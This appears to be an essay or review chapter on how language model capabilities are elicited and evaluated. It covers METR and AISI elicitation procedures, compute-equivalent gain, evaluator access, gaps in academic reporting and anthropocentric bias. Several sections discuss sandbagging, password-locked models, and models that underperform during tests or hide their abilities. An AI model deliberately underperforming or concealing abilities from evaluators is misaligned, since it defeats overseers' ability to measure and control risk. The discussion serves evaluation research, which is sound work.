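HAL also gives an example of a scaffold fault that looked like a model fault. TAU-bench Airline grades a conversation only once it formally ends, and HAL's general-purpose scaffold often stopped without formally ending it. The software therefore graded only 51 per cent of the scaffold's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. On tasks that used the airline's database, regrading raised the scaffold's accuracy from 30 to 43 per cent and closed a 13-point gap with a scaffold built for the benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a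 change, accuracy rose only from 28 to 33 per cent.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error of crediting a model with its scaffold's work. A very small model in a purpose-built pipeline found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the pipeline's hand-built parts, the model found none that an automatic check could confirm.

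### Compute-equivalent gain

Techniques that improve different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten points on a maths test may represent more or less progress than ten points on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

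1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing $C$.
2. Apply the technique and measure the new score.
3. Estimate how much computing, $C'$, it would take to train a model that reaches the new score without the technique.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the computing. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own and took the scores from earlier papers. These are some of their estimates:

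| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as much |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 for facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
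| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |

Most of the gains were above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The costs exclude labour, which may be the largest expense for a small team.

Many of the gains are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Nobody had trained an ordinary model that exactly matched Toolformer's score, so the estimate could only be "over 20". Some of the gain may also come from other differences between the two models.

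The unit also depends on how quickly a benchmark responds to more training. If each tenfold increase in computing adds $b$ points, a technique that adds $g$ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

$$\frac{C'}{C}=10^{g/b}$$

A technique that adds 5 points has a gain of 10 if $b$ is 5, but about 316 if $b$ is 2. This may explain the paper's largest gain, over 3,900 for training a model to follow instructions. Ordinary training had presumably done little to teach models to follow instructions, so any technique that did so would have a very large gain by this measure. The instruction training brought no gain on many language benchmarks.

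The figures are out of date because current reasoning models write out intermediate steps without being told to, so step-by-step prompting should add much less to their scores. The general finding has held up better. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, an undated guide, still compares the effect of elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

### What a chat window leaves out

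A developer may let outside evaluators use a model only as a customer would, by typing messages and reading replies. They can still vary the wording, add solved examples and repeat questions. They lose four things:

- Token probabilities. Without them, evaluators cannot compare the probabilities of two sentences as Hu and Levy did, or measure excess description length. They can estimate the probability of an answer by asking again and again, but an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts to appear at least once with 95 per cent confidence.
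- Weights. Without them or some other access to the model's internal activity, evaluators cannot train probes, steer the model or check whether it uses the information a probe finds.
- Fine-tuning. Evaluators lose the method that worked best on password-locked models, often with very few demonstrations.
- A version without refusals. The model may decline the tasks that matter most for safety, as the released gpt-oss-120b did on a set of biology questions.

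Someone with the weights can do all four, since she can read the probabilities and train the model not to refuse. A developer that wants to keep the weights secret could instead run the training on its own computers, using examples from the evaluators.

Even when a model is accessed through an automated connection, it may change between tests. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced the weights behind a service without notice. Services that resell access to many models could also supply versions stored at different numerical precision under the same name. A score may therefore drop because a different model was tested.

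A success through a chat window still counts, but after a failure the evaluator cannot tell whether fine-tuning would have helped.

Evaluators also need time. In 2024, METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 and could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities, because small changes to the scaffold had raised its scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

### Official access in 2026

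In 2026, government institutes could test some models that the public could not use. Riegler and colleagues give two examples. In April, Anthropic announced a restricted preview of a model it did not plan to release generally, and the UK's AISI tested it. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In June, Anthropic disabled two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a US export-control order. The government lifted the order after researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models' safeguards. Neither case shows that the testers could fine-tune the models or read their internal activity.

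Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It can demand information, request access to a model and evaluate it, and restrict the model's availability if necessary. These powers apply to the company that provides the model. Riegler and colleagues argue that the law does not clearly cover somebody who builds a scaffold around another company's model, even though the scaffold may supply much of the system's ability.

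Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should use state-of-the-art elicitation and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Their efforts should match what relevant malicious users could manage, and the tests should give the model tools and scaffolds like those it will have in expected use. The state of the art advances, so a test that met the standard in 2025 may fall short now.

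### METR's guidelines, step by step

METR (2024) published a more detailed procedure for testing a model's ability to carry out tasks on its own. It is meant to estimate what the model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, without evaluators having to make every improvement themselves. Evaluators need two sets of tasks, one for practice and one for the final test.

1. Do basic elicitation. The evaluators train the model to follow instructions, use tools and work towards a goal. They give it the best scaffold they have, with at least a command line, room for written reasoning and a way to handle long tasks.
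2. Sort the failures. They work on the causes of failure in the practice tasks, then run the final test and treat the remaining failures according to their type.
3. Look for warning signs. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task suggest that something other than ability is affecting the result. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final test suggests that the evaluators have fitted the scaffold too closely to the practice tasks.
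4. Check the procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, whose approximate score they can predict. METR also suggests trying it on a password-locked model.
5. Write a report. The evaluators read every final test run with less than a perfect score and describe why it fell short. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to do so.

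The second step depends on dividing failures into three types:

| Type | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and rerun the task, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain in the final test |
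| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain |

The evaluators may stop practising once they have dealt with all spurious failures and all other major causes of failure. They may also stop after dealing with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

If a spurious failure is caused by the model's habits, an attentive person should be able to notice and correct it without expert knowledge. The failure should also recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always gives up too early has a habit that training can probably change. But if its estimates of how many tokens a plan will need are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR counts this as a real failure.

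How an evaluator counts refusals can change the score considerably. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails 30 because it lacks the skill. An ordinary score counts the refusals as failures, which gives 50 per cent. Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals and report 62.5 per cent, while an evaluator who counts them as successes under METR's rules would report 70 per cent. METR's approach is the safest if underestimating the model would be dangerous, but it may overstate the model's ability, since it could have failed some of the tasks it refused.

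METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its advice as informed guesses. Its *autonomy evals guide*, the collection that includes the guidelines, was version 0.1 and came with a warning to expect mistakes. The procedure also assumes extensive access to the model. An evaluator with only a chat window cannot do the training in the first step and can correct for refusals only by counting them as successes.

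AISI's protocol covers similar topics but emphasizes experimental design more. Researchers are expected to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of training and report techniques that fail as well as those that work. AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what malicious users with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power could achieve.

### Bounding what people could do and what a model might do

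A score from elicitation is a lower bound on a model's ability, so evaluators need further assumptions to derive the upper bound on harm that safety decisions often require. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two cases that need different assumptions.

Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much people could get a model to do by prompting it, training it or building a scaffold around it. A team of evaluators stands in for those people, and its result is a reasonable upper bound if the team has at least as much skill, labour and access as the people it represents. The essay suggests that 100 full-time contractors could stand in for terrorists who act alone.

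This bound also assumes that conditions stay the same. If somebody publishes a better scaffold, the developer has to repeat the test, and can restrict the model if the result is worrying. But the developer cannot recall weights it has already released, and no team can anticipate everything that outside researchers may later invent.

Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates what a model might do in use without being asked, when something it encounters brings out behaviour that the tests missed. Hiring more skilled evaluators is not enough, because the model may perform worse in the tests than in use.

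The first is to prompt a version of the model that the developer has trained to help with every request. To rely on the result, the developer has to assume that:

- it has thought of the ways in which the model might underperform, such as aversion to harmful tasks, imitation of human limits or sandbagging;
- the training to be helpful has removed most of them;
- any that remain are unlikely.

The second is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous ability itself. That requires the developer to assume that:

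- a model that underperforms on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks;
- better performance earns a higher reward or a lower loss;
- training then removes the underperformance.

Each assumption can fail. Suppose a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks, chosen at random, and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is in the test half and training never corrects it. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment with Oak, for example, training on reasoning questions did not restore Oak's performance on hacking challenges.

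Training can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If people grade the answers, they may not recognise when a very capable model is holding back. If they write the demonstrations, the model may learn to work as they do even when it has a better method. The essay mentions research-engineering tests in which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, and training those agents to copy people could make them worse.

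Redwood argues that a model would have trouble hiding its abilities. If it underperforms on a few tasks, its results may look suspiciously uneven, and if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is likely to correct this. The argument is good for familiar skills such as programming, where developers know roughly what to expect, but weaker for unusual ones such as misleading a probe, because nobody knows what a normal score would be.

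Evaluators can use a chat window to estimate what customers could do with the same access, provided they work at least as hard as the customers would. They need more than a chat window to judge what people could do with stolen weights, or what a model that underperforms only during tests might do outside them.

### Settings that academic papers leave out

Readers need to know how researchers ran a test to judge how much it supports. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models in subjects such as medicine, law and education. Researchers who evaluated models that can reason before answering stated whether reasoning was on or off in 2.2 per cent of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2 per cent of full texts (111 of 524). The full-text figure is the fairer measure because abstracts have little room for such details.

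Few papers reported other settings either. Only 5.6 per cent of full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any, and 18.4 per cent of all full texts gave the date of the test. About 1.2 per cent reported every setting that applied. Yet the auditors estimated that 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the particular models tested.

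The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best model available at the time. It used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is roughly 30 per cent more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

That figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Where a paper gave no test date, the auditors assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more carefully done than most, so their figure may not apply to the rest. There is strong evidence that academic papers lag behind the best models, but only weak evidence of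 how far.

A finding may be correct even if the model tested was well behind the best one. A paper on GPT-4o may describe GPT-4o accurately, and a newer model may fail in the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best, but found no clear difference. The estimated gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

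The audit also has limitations. A language model extracted the information, although the auditors checked a sample against human judgements. They could read the full text of only 25.7 per cent of the papers. Their search probably found about 60 per cent of the relevant papers in two large subject areas.

Most of the missing information would take little space to report. Gringras and Salahshoor recommend that every paper state the exact model version, what the authors claim the result applies to and, where relevant, whether reasoning was turned on. They estimate this would take about 500 characters, or two sentences.

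## Does testing by prompt assume a humanlike mind?

A researcher can report every setting of a test and still misread the result by treating a model's failure like a person's. Millière and Rathkopf (final version in *Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) argue that evaluators of language models guard against anthropomorphism, which is crediting a model with human qualities without good evidence, but neglect anthropocentric bias. Evaluators with this bias hold a model to human standards without justifying them and refuse to consider that it might have a real ability of a different kind.

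They suspect that the neglect comes from a reasonable wish to restrain hype. Psychologists who study people use the distinction between competence and performance to question both good and bad results, while researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to explain away good ones.

### Failures with an outside cause

Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two types. They call the first auxiliary oversight. It is the tendency to assume that a failed test always shows the absence of the ability, when something outside the ability may have caused the failure. They list three kinds of outside cause:

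1. Task demands. Asking for a numbered judgement about two sentences can hide a model's grasp of grammar.
2. Limits on computation. A student who fails to solve a problem in her head may solve it at once with pen and paper, and a model may likewise need room to write out its steps.
3. Interference between mechanisms. A bilingual child can stumble over a word in one language because the word from the other gets in the way. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that even fully trained networks can run several methods for the same sum side by side, so a crude method can spoil the work of a general one.

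One objection is that this reasoning comes from human psychology, where attention or motivation can fail while knowledge stays intact. Models presumably have no such separate faculties. Millière and Rathkopf reply that explaining how any system works means picking out a few causes and assuming that everything else stays the same. A pocket calculator with a dying battery may show the wrong product even though its multiplication circuits are sound, and we can say this without assuming that it has a mind.

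The reply is convincing, but it makes failures easy to excuse, since someone can always suggest an outside cause. An evaluator should therefore test the excuse by removing the supposed obstacle, without supplying the ability, and checking whether the score rises. Millière and Rathkopf instead count a demand as significant for a system if the failure comes from parts that play no role in the system's normal successes. That criterion is harder to apply, because evaluators seldom know a large model's workings well enough to tell whether it is met.

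A short calculation shows how much depends on these causes. Let $c$ be the chance, before the test, that a model has the ability. Let $m$ be the chance that a model with the ability fails anyway, and $g$ the chance that a model without it passes. Then

$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{cm}{cm+(1-c)(1-g)}, \qquad P(\text{able}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{c(1-m)}{c(1-m)+(1-c)g}$$

Let $c$ be the initial probability that a model has an ability, $m$ the chance that it fails the test despite having the ability, and $g$ the chance that it passes without it. Suppose $c$ is 50 per cent. If $m$ and $g$ are both 5 per cent, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 5 per cent, and a pass raises it to 95. If $m$ is 40 per cent instead, a failure lowers it only to about 30 per cent, while a pass still raises it to 92. Auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking reasons for failure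 other than a lack of ability, amounts to setting $m$ to zero. Psychologists have long experience of how often people fail or pass a given kind of test for the wrong reasons, but nobody can assume that those rates hold for a language model.

### What a test by prompt needs

Inferring from a model's failure that it lacks an ability requires nearly all of the interview assumption, while only recording its successes requires very little of it.

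If a model answers new questions correctly, and the answers are hard to guess, the evaluator doesn't have to assume that it read the questions as she meant them, because most misreadings would have produced wrong answers. But she does have to choose questions that separate the intended task from likely misreadings. A model that picks the number with more digits when asked for the larger one will be right about 120 and 45, but wrong about 9.8 and 9.11. To conclude from wrong answers that the model lacks the ability, she has to rule out misreading altogether.

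An evaluator can also drop the assumption that the model tries. When a model succeeds, she can instead judge whether the success shows ability by using Harding and Sharadin's test, which checks whether the output follows relevant changes to the question. The test is less help with password-locked models, because their poor answers are still relevant to the question. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, she also has to rule out that the ability is locked behind a password.

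If testers can check a model's answer directly, for example by running a program it wrote, they don't need to assume that the answer reports what the model knows. They need that assumption when the model answers a question about itself, such as whether it will succeed at a task or how it added two numbers, and when they take a wrong answer to show that the model doesn't know something.

Whether a model's results are stable across wordings matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise from the wordings she has tried. Even then, stable results are not enough to conclude that the model can't do a task, because that conclusion also has to cover the methods she hasn't tried.

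### Who is answering?

The idea that a model answers from what it knows also assumes that a single speaker gives the answers. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose a different picture, mainly for base models. A chatbot built on such a model begins with hidden text that describes a character, often a helpful assistant. The model then continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. They call the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and compare the system to an improvising performer who has not chosen a part in advance.

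Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, and a person tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The model had never chosen an object, so the question "What were you thinking of?" had no true answer, although every reply sounded like a report of an earlier choice.

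Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording an object in a hidden monologue, and current reasoning models can do so. This works only if the software keeps the monologue from one turn to the next. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every turn, and a harness that does this would discard the object too.

This view also changes how to interpret a wrong answer. A model trained before the 2022 World Cup final may assert that France are the champions. A person who said so would hold a false belief, but the model is producing what a well-informed person would have said in 2018. Similarly, a poor answer in one role shows little about what the model could produce in another. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of its characters' capacities, and that no prompt brings out its "true authentic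 voice". On this view, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) reveals another character, not the real speaker.

This is a useful warning against inferring inability from one role, but an evaluator can't use it to predict which roles will help. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) goes further and claims that all possible characters already exist in the model, so a role prompt only has to favour the suitable ones. That implies that telling a model to be a physicist should reliably improve its physics, but Basil and colleagues found no reliable gain from expert personas, presumably because a model can play a physicist only as well as it can do physics.

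### The case for prompting

Asking questions is nevertheless a sensible way to test a language model, and for some purposes the best one. The four assumptions describe a cooperative speaker. Developers train their models to behave like one, first on text full of questions and answers and then by rewarding relevant replies. Chimpanzees and calculators have no such preparation. With the right grader, paraphrasing a question now changes many models' average scores very little, which suggests that the training has largely worked.

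A plain question may even be the fairest test, because the model has been trained so heavily on that format. Mechanical methods can introduce their own obstacles. For instance, measuring the probabilities a reasoning model assigns to possible answers before it has written any reasoning can miss most of what it can do.

Words are also a very flexible way to specify a task. An evaluator can find out in a minute whether a model can rewrite a lease as a sea shanty. To fine-tune the model on that task, she would first need examples of such shanties or a reliable way to reward good ones.

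Most importantly, people usually use these models by writing to them. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the popularity of language models partly to their ability to communicate in our own language. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 requests from real users and finds that a model handles 62 per cent of them correctly. The next users with similar requests should expect the same rate, give or take three points, whatever happens inside the model. This prediction requires a representative sample of requests but no theory of the model's mind. A translation agency that will never fine-tune a model has little reason to care what fine-tuning would reveal.

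The prediction holds only while people use the model in ordinary ways. Use changes as good prompts spread and people build scaffolds around the model. A safety evaluator also has to consider the most determined user, whose requests look nothing like those in a typical sample.

### Shallow successes and unfamiliar methods

Questions can also make a model look more able than it is. In the formula above, if $g$ is 40 per cent and $m$ is 5 per cent, a pass raises the chance that the model has the ability only to 70 per cent. In a June 2025 version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that answers sums from a giant table of memorised results. It would not be competent at addition, because it could not answer a sum missing from the table. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could get a perfect score on such sums by memorising every answer. There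 are about $8\times10^{39}$ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far too many for any table.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability merely because it works differently from a person, even when it does the task as well or better. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the second type of anthropocentric bias. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible the computation is. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding, with one path for the rough size and another for the last digit, doesn't count against it. The last-digit path may well rely on memorised facts, just as people rely on having learned that 6 plus 9 makes 15.

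Generality comes in degrees, so an evaluator has to state the range over which the method should work. For example, a method that fails on twenty-digit numbers may be adequate for adding up shopping bills.

Linguists have long argued over a similar dismissal, that language models merely capture how people use words and lack the underlying competence that interests linguists. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this dismissal premature. Experiments suggest that models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences, although he describes the evidence as tentative.

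Someone might object that human cognition is the only yardstick available, because humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that works with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kind" for a category that guides a search without setting the conditions for success. For example, someone looking for memory in a model might start from human memory without requiring the model's memory to fade with time. They also argue that whether a model has an ability should be an empirical question. If the definition of an ability includes how the human brain carries it out, no experiment on a model could give a positive result.

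### An inflated yardstick

The human standard for comparison can also be inaccurate. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) describes a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which combines human-centred definitions with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. He traces the exaggeration to introspection and to cultural traditions that present human thought as rational and independent of its surroundings.

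Animal researchers have sometimes given humans support that they didn't give the animals. In some comparisons, children sat on the lap of somebody they knew and were tested by a member of their own species, while chimpanzees faced human strangers through a plastic screen. Researchers who assumed that people don't depend on such support had no reason to notice the difference.

Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000. But people tend to undercount human experience. They treat an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, whereas Buckner suggests that tens of thousands would be fairer. He cites a rate of 10 to 12 images a second for human vision, which gives 6,000 to 7,200 views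 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. His figure is probably generous because most successive views are nearly identical, but a count of one is clearly too low.

Buckner also cites experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers ask someone to choose between options, secretly swap the chosen option for another, and then ask why they chose it. Most people readily justify the option they did not choose. People can therefore give false explanations of their own behavior too, as a model does when it gets a sum right but misdescribes how it did so.

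Buckner deliberately leaves language out and discusses mainly image classifiers and game-playing programs, so applying his argument to chatbots requires a further inference. Showing that people share a fault undermines the claim that it sets machines apart, but this has limited practical force because anyone who relies on the machine still has to deal with the fault. Buckner also allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people.

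### What people contribute to the mechanical methods

The mechanical methods avoid some parts of the interview assumption, but people still design a large part of each test.

| Method | What people supply | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | Development questions and a scoring rule | Abilities that the questions don't cover |
| Probability comparison | Pairs of texts and a verdict on which is right | Patterns about which people have no opinion |
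| Probes | Labels for the training examples | Information that matches no label |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Examples of good work, or a choice among a model's answers | Methods that no example contains |
| Reinforcement learning | A rule for rewards | Good solutions that the rule does not recognise |
| Scaffolds | Tools, and often the division into steps | Ways of working that don't fit them |

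The most basic human contribution is the task. Prompt search and fine-tuning look for a better method $e$ in $s(M,e,T)$, but they don't change the task $T$. *Human tests for machine models*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, examines how volunteers built BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The volunteers based their tasks on everyday ideas of language, cognition and intelligence. A good prompt search would improve the scores on those tasks without showing whether these ideas suit the models.

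In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) analyze hundreds of thousands of articles and find that human terms are common in research on language models and becoming more so. They identify five assumptions behind this vocabulary, including that models should reason in natural language and that tests designed for people suit models. Word counts can't establish what researchers believe, since "reasoning" may just be convenient shorthand. But the assumption that models should reason in natural language does appear in practice, for example in scaffolds that carry a model's work forward as written notes. A model can also work through intermediate steps without putting them into words, as Huginn-0125 does when it improves its answer by repeating an internal computation.

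A probe finds only what its labels describe, but some methods start from the network instead of from human labels. In activity maximisation, a program alters an image until one unit in an image classifier responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images include mixtures such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". These look alien, but Buckner reports that researchers obtained similarly strange images when they applied the method to a neuron in a live monkey. Searching without human labels is less biased, but the results are hard to name.

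Some graders favour familiar solutions more than others. The proof checker Lean accepts any valid proof, however strange, but a person marking the working may prefer methods she recognises. Buckner describes a 2018 study in which Ehsan and colleagues showed people several kinds of explanation for a program's moves in the video game Frogger. People preferred explanations modelled on what human players had said, and they liked an explanation less the more accurately it described the real cause of the move. Rewarding a model according to such ratings would favour familiar explanations over accurate ones.

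### Abilities that nobody can describe

People can often recognise a correct result without being able to describe how to reach it. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of folded proteins, outperformed researchers who had spent their careers on the problem. Anyone with a laboratory measurement of a protein can check the prediction, so testing AlphaFold doesn't require understanding its method.

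Ilyas and colleagues provided more direct evidence with adversarial images, which contain changes too small for people to notice but large enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Networks they trained only on such images did well on ordinary photographs, and accuracy on those photographs fell when they removed the features that made networks vulnerable. The networks were apparently using real patterns that people don't see. Buckner suggests that programs like AlphaFold may rely on similar features, but this is speculation.

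Evaluators can find an ability even when humans have no description of its method, as long as they can check the outcome. They can do this for many dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, where an evaluator can record that an attack succeeded even if she has never seen the technique before.

An ability whose goal nobody can state is much harder to find. Without a stated goal, an evaluator can't write queries or define success, so $s(M,e,T)$ has no value. Nor can the evaluator prompt for the ability, demonstrate it or reward it. The evaluator might still find traces of it in a model's predictions. Suppose one model needs 8,000 bits to encode an unfamiliar text and another needs 7,500. The second model has learned regularities that save 500 more bits on that text, and nobody had to name them in advance. The difference might come from an interesting ability or only from better knowledge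 of how the author uses punctuation.

Millière and Rathkopf recommend starting from human categories and repeatedly revising them in the light of behavioural tests and studies of a model's internal workings. Millière's chapter gives a modest example from 2013, in which Boleda and colleagues expected that adjectives such as "alleged" and "possible", which linguists group together, would be especially hard to combine with nouns in an early type of language model. The difficulty turned out to depend more on how typical the combination of adjective and noun was. They therefore replaced their original category with a different one, although people already understood that one too.
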